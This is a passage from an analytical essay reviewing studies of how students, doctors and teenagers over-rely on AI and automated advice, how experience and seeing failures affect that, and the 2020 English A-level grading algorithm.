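The damage to the students' sense of how well they were doing may be more serious. On a three-point scale, their average confidence was 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students with misleading explanations were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. In a hospital, an unsure student might ask a senior doctor, but one who has just read a convincing explanation may see no need to.

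Students were also misled more often when the explanation was more persuasive. On the questions with the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students who saw them chose the promoted wrong answer, compared with 18% of those who saw no explanation. On the questions with less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%.

Teng and colleagues conclude that AI falsehoods harm novices more than correct guidance helps them. But if students believed whatever they read, correct explanations should have raised their accuracy far above 23%. Perhaps they did not because they pointed less clearly to an option than the misleading explanations did. If so, the imbalance may not apply to a chatbot that states its answer plainly whether it is right or wrong.

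The trial also had no group of experienced doctors, so it cannot show that practice would have protected the students. No one received the same explanations from a textbook or a lecturer, either. A novice who believes a false explanation from an AI might believe it from anyone who seems to know the subject.

### Doctors with more practice

Dratsch's 2023 study of mammograms compared radiologists with different amounts of experience, and the most experienced were best at resisting the AI's wrong readings. Moderately experienced radiologists were right only 24.8% of the time when the AI was wrong, not much better than the least experienced. The AI was fictitious, so better technology since 2023 does not make the result out of date. However, every radiologist saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so it is hard to say how many of the errors the suggestions caused.

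Orson Xu and colleagues published a larger comparison in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. These explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was wrong.

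Laypeople can still come out ahead overall. If both figures are in percentage points and p is the share of cases the AI gets right, the average change in accuracy is

13 × p − 21 × (1 − p)

The AI's answers raise laypeople's accuracy on average when the AI is right more than 21/34 of the time, or about 62%. An AI that is right 90% of the time would raise it by 9.6 points, even though laypeople lose more from each wrong answer than they gain from each right one. Their scores would be higher because the AI was good, not because they had learned to judge it.

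The contrast between laypeople and physicians is hard to interpret because the two groups had different tasks. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, laypeople judged whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had the harder job of listing the conditions an image might show. Physicians and medical students make a better comparison because both did the clinicians' task. The students accepted wrong advice noticeably more often than the physicians.

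Xu and colleagues also found that the people who deferred most to the AI had done worst without it. Performance without the AI is more direct evidence of skill than a job title. But the finding does not show that the weaker performers were careless, since they had more reason to defer.

Two other medical studies differ on how much experience helps. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested primary care physicians and medical students on images of eardrums. The most experienced physicians were the most accurate, and wrong suggestions did not mislead them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, qualified radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers grouped all the radiographers together, and a newly qualified one may be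 little better than a final-year student. Together with the weak results of Dratsch's middle group, this suggests that protection against wrong AI advice may take years of practice to develop.

Even trained physicians may need to diagnose a case themselves before they can judge an AI's suggestion. Xu and colleagues found that physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis, especially if the suggestion came with an explanation. A physician who sees the suggestion first may never form her own diagnosis, and so may have nothing to compare it with.

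### What else separates experts from novices

These comparisons make it likely that experts follow fewer wrong answers than novices, but it is much less certain that practice without a machine is the reason. A radiologist with twenty years' experience has read thousands of images unaided, but she also differs from a student in other ways. She has learned from patients' later test results whether she was right, has probably seen software fail, is accountable for her mistakes, and has colleagues she can ask. People who were poor at reading images may also have left the profession before reaching twenty years.

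The reasons matter because they call for different kinds of teaching. If unaided practice protects people from over-trust, a school should have pupils solve problems without a chatbot. If the protection comes from finding out afterwards whether an answer was right, pupils could use a chatbot and still be protected, as long as someone marked the results. And if experts mostly check because they are responsible for the outcome, a skilled fourteen-year-old might still copy a chatbot's answers into homework that nobody will read.

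To reject a wrong answer, a student has to look for an error, recognise it, and trust her own judgement over the machine's. Unaided practice helps most with recognising errors, as it did for the girls who caught ChatGPT's multiplication error by working out the sum. It might make a student less inclined to look, if she is tired of doing sums, and it could raise or lower her confidence, depending on how well she did. This may be why experience reduces over-reliance in most of these studies but doesn't remove it.

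If over-reliance on automation comes from a lack of practice, young people would over-rely on it most in tasks that older people have done many times and young people have not. Age would make much less difference in tasks that are new to everyone.

### Whether AI stops the skill from forming

The novices discussed so far lacked skill because they had just started training. Young people who use AI from the beginning might never acquire the skill, because the machine does the work for them. Doctors who write about medical education call this never-skilling. Deskilling is losing a skill, and mis-skilling is learning to do a task wrongly, for example by picking up a machine's mistakes. In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) note warnings of deskilling among experienced clinicians and of never-skilling and mis-skilling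 in the next generation.

Losing a skill, never learning it, and learning it wrongly from a machine could each lead to over-reliance. A bookkeeper who has let software do the adding for ten years may be slow at it, but she remembers that totals can be checked. A pupil who never learned to add up a column may not know what to check. A pupil who learned from a chatbot that 2(x + 3) equals 2x + 3 may check its next answer carefully and still approve it, because her own working contains the same mistake.

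Ong and colleagues compare these fears with earlier worries that calculators would destroy children's grasp of mathematics. Those worries proved unfounded, as schools protected the basic skills and moved on to higher-level reasoning. But they also point out that AI now does some of the judging and interpreting central to a doctor's expertise, which is a reason to doubt the comparison. A calculator is also almost never wrong if the user presses the right keys, so a child who cannot do long division rarely needs to catch its mistakes.

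The best-known experiment on school pupils is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they took an exam without AI. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbooks, some had a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT, and some had a version designed to give hints but not the answer.

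| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The percentages are relative to the average score of students without AI. If those students averaged 30 marks out of 100 in the exam, the students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 25. The chatbot helped them finish the exercises but left them less able to do similar ones alone, and they did not realise they had learned less.

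The hint-giving tutor avoided the harm, but it didn't improve exam results. Students who used it scored more than twice as high in the practice sessions as students who practised without AI, but no better in the exam. Its hints may not have been the only reason it did better than the ordinary chatbot, because the researchers had also given it the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes, which made its help more reliable.

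Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 people who already knew Python to write code with a library that was new to them, half with an AI assistant and half without. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and had not finished the coding significantly faster.

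The largest gap was on questions about debugging, which means finding and fixing faults in code. These questions are the closest either experiment comes to measuring whether people could catch a machine's mistakes. Participants without the assistant had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which may have been useful practice. Some people who used the assistant also learned well, particularly those who asked it to explain ideas. But they chose to use it that way, and may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

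Both experiments support the claim that letting AI do the work can keep a skill from forming, at least over a few hours. Neither tested whether the students or programmers were then more likely to follow wrong answers from AI. A second exam, in which everyone had a chatbot with planted errors, could have tested this. The Turkish students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot might have accepted more of the errors because they knew less maths or because they had got used to copying. Telling these explanations apart would take further tests.

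A machine can leave part of the task to its user. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students dealt with faults in a ship's systems. One group had to enter readings from the affected systems into a program, while the other used a program that diagnosed the fault by itself. Both programs gave the same advice, but students took more wrong actions with the fully automatic one. When the researchers removed both programs, the students who had entered readings approached the faults in a more structured way.

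### Learning with AI and catching its errors

One medical experiment tested both parts of the argument, learning the skill and using it when a machine makes errors. In *Tool and Tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 336 second-year medical students (average age 23) to judge from chest scans whether a lung growth was cancerous. The students had almost no skill at this beforehand. After a one-hour lecture, they attended a 25-minute workshop on real cases. In half the workshops, the lecturer went through an AI's markings on ten scans, including its estimate of the chance of cancer. The other half used no AI.

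All the students then diagnosed 30 scans, half of them with the AI's help and half without. Among students who worked without it, those trained with AI scored higher than those trained without it, which is the opposite of never-skilling. The result may differ from the Turkish experiment's because the AI was part of the lesson and did not do the students' work for them. However, students who had trained with AI but then worked alone missed more of the cancers.

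Among the students who had the AI's help during the test, the two kinds of training led to the following results.

| | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's correct diagnoses followed | 84.5% | 77.2% |
| AI's wrong diagnoses followed | 34.5% | 33.3% |

The over-reliance rate, in the bottom row, was practically the same in both groups. Learning without the machine did not help students catch its mistakes, and it made them reject more of its correct diagnoses. Because He and colleagues assigned the training at random, differences in talent or caution are unlikely to explain these results.

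Both groups followed far fewer wrong diagnoses than Dratsch's least experienced radiologists appear to have. The kind of advice may be part of the reason, since an estimated 55% chance of cancer is easier to disagree with than a definite verdict. The diagnosis was also a choice between two options, so a student who ignored the AI and guessed would have rejected about half of its errors by chance.

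The result seems to conflict with Kessel and Wickens, whose students caught more failures after three days of steering. The medical students' lack of similar practice may explain the difference. Whether trained with AI or without it, they had learned mainly by watching a recorded lecturer interpret scans for 25 minutes.

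## Having seen a system fail

A student who can't do a task herself can still learn that a machine gets it wrong if someone shows her its mistakes. In a series of experiments in Berlin, Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues tested whether seeing such mistakes makes people more careful. The participants, mostly engineering students in their twenties, looked after the air supply of a simulated spacecraft with help from a computer program.

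The air supply normally ran by itself, but now and then a valve stuck or a sensor broke. The program then raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested how to deal with it. Students could accept the diagnosis at once or first check it by clicking on the relevant gauges. The computer logged every click, so the researchers had separate measures of how much students checked and how often they followed wrong advice.

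### Being warned and seeing it happen

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to use a program that diagnoses faults. Some saw it give false diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could fail. The first group later checked more of the gauges before accepting a diagnosis.

It is less clear whether participants who had seen the system fail also made fewer commission errors. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), only five participants (21%) followed a false diagnosis in the test. If four of them had only been warned and the fifth had seen failures, a split at least that uneven would still arise by chance about a third of the time, assuming groups of equal size.

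In the same year, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested missed alarms, a different kind of failure. They warned all 23 students that the program could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half the students, the program missed two of the ten faults during training. After each training session, the experimenter told students how well they had detected the faults, to make sure they noticed the program's misses.

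In the test that followed, the program handled most faults correctly but missed two and gave a false diagnosis for the last one.

| Error in the test | Only warned | Had met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the program missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault it missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups had only about ten people each, but the difference in the first row is too large to be due to chance. The warning alone had little effect. Once the warned students had experienced one missed alarm in the test, they did almost as well as those who had experienced two in training. This supports the premise that a useful comparison comes mainly from first-hand experience.

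However, students who had experienced missed alarms were no better at resisting a false diagnosis. They looked at the gauges more often while no alarm was showing (19 clicks a minute, compared with 14), but they checked the program's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. The earlier group checked diagnoses more after experiencing false ones, but did not look out for missed alarms.

Bahner and colleagues see some benefit in this, because a program that misses alarms may still diagnose faults well. But it also limits how much a user can learn from a single bad experience. A student who catches a chatbot inventing a reference may start checking its references but not its arithmetic.

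### How trust falls and recovers

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch then studied how trust changes after a failure. Each of their 88 students worked with the program until it gave a false diagnosis at the end of the session, after either 5 or 20 correct ones in a row. For half the students, it had also given a false diagnosis at the start.

The researchers tracked trust among the students who saw 20 correct diagnoses. An early failure cut their trust sharply, and it was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered over the next ten, but never reached the level of students who had seen no failure. Students who had seen the early failure also checked more, looking at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust returned. A questionnaire about trust halfway through would have given the impression that the lesson was wearing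 off, although their behaviour had hardly changed.

Commission errors also fell, from 9 of 44 students without an early failure to 2 of 44 with one. The breakdown is less encouraging.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Followed it, no early failure | Followed it, early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Almost all the benefit was among students who had seen only five correct diagnoses in between. Among those who had seen 20, the groups differed by one person. The numbers are too small to tell whether the protection faded or the second row is a fluke. The session lasted about two hours, which was too short to show whether one failure would still make a student careful at the end of a school term.

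More checking doesn't always reduce errors either. Of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, but four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had just seen. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who followed a false diagnosis had also opened all the necessary readings, but they had spent less time on each one than students who caught the error. Similarly, a pupil who opens the textbook but only glances at the page may miss the date that contradicts her chatbot.

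These results are in tension with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey's later experiment suggests that a real failure can at least reduce it. The review also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. That could be true even if seeing a failure helps, since practice with a program that is always right gives people no failures to learn from.

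It is harder to say whether trust fell by the right amount. Among students who had seen no early failure, the false diagnosis at the end erased all the trust they had gained from 20 correct ones. The estimation formula used earlier for a student and her AI gives a much smaller change. After 20 right answers and no errors, the estimated reliability is 21/22, or 95%, and one wrong answer lowers it to 21/23, or 91%. This suggests that the students overreacted, but they rated their trust on a ten-point scale, and nobody knows how far a rating should drop on that scale when reliability falls by four percentage points.

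### Disillusionment is not calibration

The ChatGPT workshops for middle-school girls provide rare evidence about younger users after they learn that a system has been wrong. The girls had accepted most of ChatGPT's wrong answers before Solyst and colleagues revealed the right ones and discussed them with the group.

At the start of the session, the girls easily thought of uses for ChatGPT but struggled to name drawbacks. After the answers came out, they named them more quickly. One pointed out that a patient could die if ChatGPT got medical instructions wrong. Another asked why anyone should trust it with medical questions when it couldn't do a multiplication. Solyst and colleagues call this a shift from over-trust to disillusionment, meaning a more realistic view of what the system can do.

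The researchers inferred the shift from group discussion and did not give the girls a second set of answers to judge. A girl who had just watched adults expose three errors would know what sort of comment they hoped for, but she might still accept the next neatly numbered list of steps.

Even if the girls' trust really fell, it could have fallen too far. Three of the five answers in the workshop were wrong, because the researchers wanted to show ChatGPT's limits. A girl who took these five as typical would estimate its reliability at (2 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 43%, using Laplace's rule of succession. If ChatGPT was actually right 80% of the time on the questions she would normally ask, she would now underestimate it by 37 percentage points, whereas before the workshop she could have overestimated it by at most 20.

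Her classmate's argument from multiplication to medicine is also doubtful. It would be a good argument about a person, since someone who can't multiply probably hasn't qualified as a doctor. But AI systems' abilities are uneven in a different way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems answer expert-level science questions but still struggle with some simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in an image. ChatGPT's failure at long multiplication was therefore little evidence either way about its medical knowledge.

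Straight after discussing AI's drawbacks, the girls in the longer workshop still suggested that future AI could provide therapy, end world hunger and cure cancer. These hopes needn't contradict their doubts about ChatGPT, but they show that a girl can think quite differently about the present system and AI in general.

A student also needs to know which answers to doubt. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a student who used to copy everything becomes suspicious and rejects 40 answers at random. She keeps 60 answers, of which 48 are right. If she can solve half of the other 40 questions herself, her total is 68. Her over-reliance rate has fallen from 100% to 60%, but her score has also fallen, from 80 to 68. Her suspicion would raise her score only if she were much more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one.

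People can rely too little on an automated system and still put in too little effort themselves. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave an AI's predictions too little weight, yet worked less hard when the AI was confident. They underused the AI mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. Showing such people more of the AI's mistakes would not correct their overconfidence, and might give them another excuse to ignore the AI.

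### General experience of AI

Most people get their ideas about AI from the news, from friends and from using it, rather than from a planned series of failures. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined how this background relates to reliance among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then usually received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's familiarity with AI (such as having heard about it from friends or the news), knowledge of it (two difficult quiz questions) and experience (programming, or using applications that they recognised as AI). The table shows the study's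 estimates of how often people changed their answer after a suggestion from the AI.

| Type of background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn describe a pattern in which people with no background in AI are wary of it, those with a little trust it too readily, and those with a lot have learned its limits. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

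The fall at the top is less certain than it looks in the table. The 16% for combined background matches the fitted curve at a score of 1, but the highest score in the study's summary statistics is 0.86. At that score the curve gives about 19%, practically the same as for people with no background. The curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and more than three quarters of participants scored below that. In the raw averages, the peak comes earlier, near the average score of 0.22.

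If the pattern is real, it contradicts premise 4 as a general rule, because the people with the least background were not the most reliant. The result of comparing "experienced" and "inexperienced" users would also depend on how much experience each group had. A study comparing people with no background to people with a little would find that experience increases reliance, while one comparing people with a little to people with a lot would find the opposite. A child who has just started using a chatbot may be growing more reliant with experience, which would fit the earlier example of a student who starts out neutral and comes to over-trust an AI by using it without noticing its errors.

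But the study doesn't test that explanation. The AI's suggestion was correct half the time, so changing an answer was often right. The background score also didn't record whether people had ever seen an AI fail, and someone could score well just by programming and reading the news. The result closest to a test of calibration is that, among people who did badly in the practice rounds, accuracy when using the AI's suggestions rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

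In a follow-up using the same task, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, where all students learn about using AI. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answer in 14% of the rounds with advice, and the comparison group did so in 23%. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely to follow a mistaken AI.

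The cadets trusted AI about as much as the other young adults did, averaging 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was said to be, changing their answer nearly twice as often for one that had "undergone extensive testing" as for one still in development. The other young adults hardly distinguished between the two. A calibrated user ought to respond to such descriptions as the cadets did, although it did not help them in this experiment, because the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other.

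These results should not all be credited to lessons about AI. The cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, while the comparison group identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have much more reason to take advice. The cadets also took the test in 2025 and the others in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the training made the difference.

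### Knowing little about AI and wanting to use it

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) seems at first to support premise 4 more directly. Using data from several countries and six further studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel found that people who knew less about AI were usually more receptive to it. They measured knowledge objectively. By receptivity they meant people's interest in having AI do tasks for them, as ARF's *Lower AI literacy predicts greater receptivity to AI, this study finds* explains.

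Wanting AI to do a task is different from believing it will do the task well. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it, and that differences in how capable people thought AI was did not explain this. Those who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities. These results suggest why an uninformed teenager might be keen to use a chatbot, but they don't show that she over-trusts it.

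The distinction may also explain why this pattern differs from the one Horowitz and Kahn found, in which people with the least background were less reliant than those with a little. According to Longoni's summary, the link depends on whether a task seems to require distinctly human qualities. Writing a personal essay does, but identifying an aircraft from the shape of its wings probably doesn't. A pupil who knows little about AI could be especially tempted to hand over the essay but willing to do her own arithmetic.

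### Why ordinary use may teach little

Manzey and colleagues describe two opposing processes. Each correct answer raises a user's trust a little and makes checking seem less worthwhile. When she skips a check and nothing bad happens, she finds it easier to skip the next one. A failure has a stronger effect in the opposite direction, but only if she notices it. Heavy use of chatbots therefore won't necessarily make people careful, even though every chatbot makes mistakes.

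A student will notice fewer failures as systems improve. The table shows how many answers she would have to read for an even chance of noticing at least one error, assuming that errors occur independently.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Share of errors she notices | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 6 |
| 98% | 60% | 58 |
| 98% | 10% | 347 |

She will probably catch the weaker chatbot in a mistake on her first evening of homework, but she could use the better one for most of a school year without seeing any if its errors are also hard to spot. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

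Errors are also becoming harder to recognise. Kahn and colleagues observe that today's AI systems tend to fail by producing something plausible but false, whereas a crash or a string of nonsense would be obvious. Users may discover an error late or not at all. If a student copies a wrong date into her essay, her teacher may miss it, or may correct it two weeks later, when she no longer remembers whether the date came from the chatbot, the textbook or her own notes.

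It may not matter much if a student never learns of a chatbot's rare errors. If she believes that a 98% accurate chatbot is always right, she overestimates its accuracy by only two percentage points. She runs a greater risk when she trusts it on harder questions because it was right about easy ones. Suppose her chatbot is right 99% of the time about famous wars but only 60% of the time about the history of her own town, which few people have written about. After a year of essays on famous wars, she would have good reason to trust it and no reason to suspect that it would be less accurate for her local history project.

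## Having met explanations and human checks

A student who doubts a chatbot's account of her town's history can check it at the library. She has much less chance of checking a program that chooses the videos she sees or flags her essay as plagiarism, because she seldom learns what a different program, or a person, would have decided. The most distinctive claim in the argument from missing experience is that people in this position will not notice the lack of reasons and reviews if they have never been given reasons for a machine's decision or had one reviewed.

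### Systems young people use and systems used on them

In the latest EU Kids Online survey, cited by the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds in 17 European countries had used generative AI in the past month. These teenagers choose when to open a chatbot and whether to copy its answer, so researchers can plant wrong answers and count how many the teenagers follow. Other systems make decisions about teenagers without their agreement. Feeds select their videos, moderation programs delete their posts, and some schools use software to mark their work or monitor their laptops. When a program deletes a girl's post, she has no answer to accept or reject, so researchers can only ask whether she realises that a program deleted it, whether she thinks the decision was fair, and whether she tries to reverse it.

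Chatbots also give far more explanations than feeds, which usually just show the next video. A fourteen-year-old who uses a chatbot for homework every day may have read more explanations from machines than her parents have. Those explanations may have little to do with how the chatbot reached its answers, like the working ChatGPT displayed for its wrong multiplication, but she has almost certainly noticed that machines give reasons.

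The explanations and human checks that young people haven't met therefore mostly belong to systems used on them, while the experiments on over-reliance mostly tested systems that people consult. The argument needs evidence that not expecting a feed to be overseen makes people trust a chatbot more.

### What teenagers know about algorithmic decisions

In 2017 and 2018, researchers from Nottingham, Oxford and elsewhere ran two-hour discussions called youth juries for the UnBias project. *A call to action* (Portillo, Dowthwaite and colleagues, 2024) analysed 25 of them, with 260 participants whose average age was 14.8. Four in five used search engines several times a day, but 45% felt they knew only a little about how such services rank information, and another 24% felt they knew not much or nothing. According to UnBias' *Youth Juries* (2018), many participants did not know that companies sell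 personal data to one another, and some were very surprised to find out.

*Algorithmic Awareness* (Brisson-Boivin and McAleese, 2021) describes similar gaps among 22 Canadians aged 13 to 17 who took part in online focus groups run by MediaSmarts, a media literacy organisation. Most knew little or nothing about algorithms at the start. They then played a three-round card game in which they tried to work out a video site's hidden rules for promoting videos and advertisements. Many had thought that a site tailored recommendations to them as individuals, and disliked learning that it also based them on what similar users liked.

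In *“Suddenly, a Whole Hour Is Gone”* (2025), a German study of 31 people aged 16 to 24, the Leibniz Institute for Media Research similarly reports that young people tend to overlook how TikTok's algorithm may expose them to manipulation.

But some of the Canadians had noticed a lot on their own. Logan, 17, had been giving Google false information about his income. He got car advertisements when he claimed to earn $300,000 a year but not when he claimed to earn minus $10, which gave him a comparison that no adult had arranged. Nathaniel, 17, missed the days when YouTube showed him advertisements unrelated to his interests. If baselines shift as argued, a child who joined YouTube later wouldn't miss such advertisements, having never known them.

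### Whether they asked for explanations unprompted

All the youth juries agreed that some form of transparency was important for a fairer online world. However, transparency was a planned topic of the sessions. In the second series of juries, a covered box represented an algorithm whose workings nobody can see. The script for the last half hour had the facilitator uncover it one side at a time and ask participants what they would like to know. UnBias' *Theme 2*, part of a guide for people running their own juries, recommends discussing real cases of algorithmic bias before the break, a practice that had left earlier jurors "ready and primed to discuss the issues".

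The Canadians' requests were somewhat more spontaneous. They already asked for transparency after the first round of the game, and none of the sample questions that Brisson-Boivin and McAleese list for that round mentions explanations. But they had just been guessing at a hidden formula, which would make most people want to see it. After the third round, the facilitators asked them directly whether they would want to know why a site had recommended something.

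Requests for contact with a human were rarer. The juries' main recommendations were clearer terms and conditions, more control over algorithms, more regulation and more education. In Canada, when facilitators asked who was responsible for preventing bias, Tyler, 16, wanted someone to watch the algorithm closely and test it a lot. Erin, 17, wanted platforms to look immediately into posts that users reported for prejudice. These are human checks, but neither teenager asked for a person to review a decision made about them.

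This may be because both projects concentrated on feeds, searches and advertisements, and few people would want to discuss an unsuitable advertisement with a company's staff. When the Canadians discussed jobs and mortgages, Logan pointed out that mistakes there could change someone's life.

If the argument is right, young people will want explanations only after someone has shown them the alternative. Both projects roughly fit this sequence, but they would also fit it if participants were telling friendly adults what they seemed to want to hear, or if they had objected all along and nobody had asked. To separate these possibilities, researchers could ask teenagers an open question about what they would change on the sites they use, before anyone mentions algorithms, and repeat it a month after the session. They could then compare the answers with those of teenagers who had attended a session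 on something else.

Two remarks from the juries show where a comparison can come from. One participant wanted sites to be more open about their recommendations and mentioned that Amazon had an option to "fix this recommendation". This teenager had seen one company let users correct its algorithm and could ask the same of others. Another participant said that employment law forbids discrimination but that discrimination by an algorithm would be harder to prove. This participant had probably learned about the law from other people, which counts against the premise that useful comparisons come mainly from first-hand experience.

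Teenagers who had seldom received an explanation from a platform could also tell a useful one from a useless one and say what a good one would contain. The facilitators showed them a flowchart, some computer code and a formula that Facebook had used to explain its news feed. One participant estimated that 95% of people would not understand the code, and another advised companies, "Don't release the code, release what the code does".

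### Objecting and seeing no use in it

A teenager who never complains about a feed may have noticed the problem and given up. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) describe digital resignation as wanting to control the information companies have about you but feeling unable to. They argue that it is a rational response to surveillance and that routine corporate practices encourage it. Sahil, 15, one of the Canadians, gave a plausible example of such a practice. He thought companies put alarming facts in the fine print so that they had "technically told users" who would never read it.

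Many youth jury participants felt powerless too. They could not use a site without accepting its terms, and they could not fully delete what they had posted. Sahil, however, knew that Californian law let people opt out of the sale of their data. He said he would prefer that option but worried that a site would then make worse recommendations.

*When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) extends the idea from privacy to AI. In workshops with German students aged 15 to 18, the researchers repeatedly heard that AI was inevitable and that students had little power over their own futures. Students set limits on their screen time, switched them off again, and blamed themselves instead of the apps' design. One said, "I think we're all just getting dumber". Students who talk like this have noticed a loss, whether or not they are right about its cause. But the workshops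 covered predictive analytics and popular stories about AI, so these students, too, had been prompted. The article develops a concept and does not measure how common the feeling is.

Knowing more about algorithms doesn't necessarily lead people to act. The Berkman Klein Center's *Trapped by what they know* (2025) summarises a study by Myojung Chung, who found that young adults with a stronger understanding of algorithms were less likely to correct misinformation or seek out diverse perspectives on social media. Chung calls this algorithmic cynicism. The finding is a correlation, and leaving a stranger's false post alone is different from accepting a decision about oneself. *Perceived personal and societal data harms shape users’ data control preferences* (Gagrčin, Toth and colleagues, 2026) examines attitudes to control more directly. Young Europeans who perceived harm to themselves tended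 to give up on individual control, while those who perceived harm to democracy supported both personal and regulatory protections.

Resignation and missing experience can both keep young users from speaking up, but users would react differently to help depending on the cause. Suppose researchers give some teenagers a lesson about explanations and appeals, others a quick and effective way to appeal against a feed's decisions, and a third group both.

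| What the teenager receives | If she has never met a review | If she is resigned |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson only | Begins to want appeals | Little change, because she already wants them |
| Working appeal only | Seldom uses it at first | Uses it once she sees that it works |
| Both | Uses it | Uses it |

People who see an appeal button also learn that appeals exist, so the difference in the second row might last only a few days. That difference would still be worth measuring, because telling a resigned teenager about a system's faults would probably make her gloomier without changing what she does.

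### England's 2020 A-level grades

In 2020 an algorithm made an important decision about young people who could see an alternative. The government had cancelled A-levels because of the pandemic. English students usually take these exams at 18, and universities use them to select applicants. Teachers instead estimated the grade each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, then used an algorithm to standardise the results.

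For most classes, the algorithm predicted how many of each grade the school should receive from its results in the previous three years, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. It then gave out those grades in the order in which teachers had ranked the students. Suppose a teacher awarded the top grade, A*, to three students in a class of 20, but the algorithm predicted only one. The students ranked second and third would each get an A, although nobody had compared their work with that of A* students elsewhere. Teachers' estimates counted directly only in small classes.

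Brisson-Boivin and McAleese use an algorithm of this type to illustrate bias, though they don't name England. If it predicts that students at schools in poorer areas will do as badly as earlier students there did, it lowers their grades and effectively punishes them for being poor.

Students received their results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, left about 59% unchanged and raised about 2%. Students could ask their schools what grade their teachers had given them, and many who had lost university places protested. On 17 August, the government and Ofqual gave way and let students keep whichever grade was higher, their teachers' or the algorithm's.

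These events fit the argument well. Throughout school, the students had received marks from teachers, who could explain them and be persuaded to reconsider. They also had a second grade to compare with the algorithm's. In ordinary years, exam boards also use statistical predictions when they set grade boundaries, to keep standards comparable from year to year. These predictions rarely lead to street protests, and a student who just misses an A never sees the grade that another method would have given her. But she has also sat an exam, which may make her more willing to accept the result.

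The protests do not prove the argument, because students also stood to lose university places. Nearly all those who could see that the algorithm's grade differed from their teachers' estimate had also been marked down, so the effect of seeing the difference is hard to separate from the effect of the lower grade. The algorithm raised 2% of grades. If the students who received them had also distrusted it, this would suggest that seeing the difference mattered in itself. Another useful comparison would have been with students who were marked down but never learned their teachers' estimates.

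The teachers' grades were not a reliable standard either. After they replaced most of the algorithm's lower grades, the share of A-level grades at A or A* rose to about 38%, from about 25% in 2019. Teachers had been generous overall, so some students probably deserved the lower grade, but nobody could say which ones. Comparing an automated result with a human one can therefore make people less trusting without making them better at judging when to trust.

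### Human decisions are opaque too

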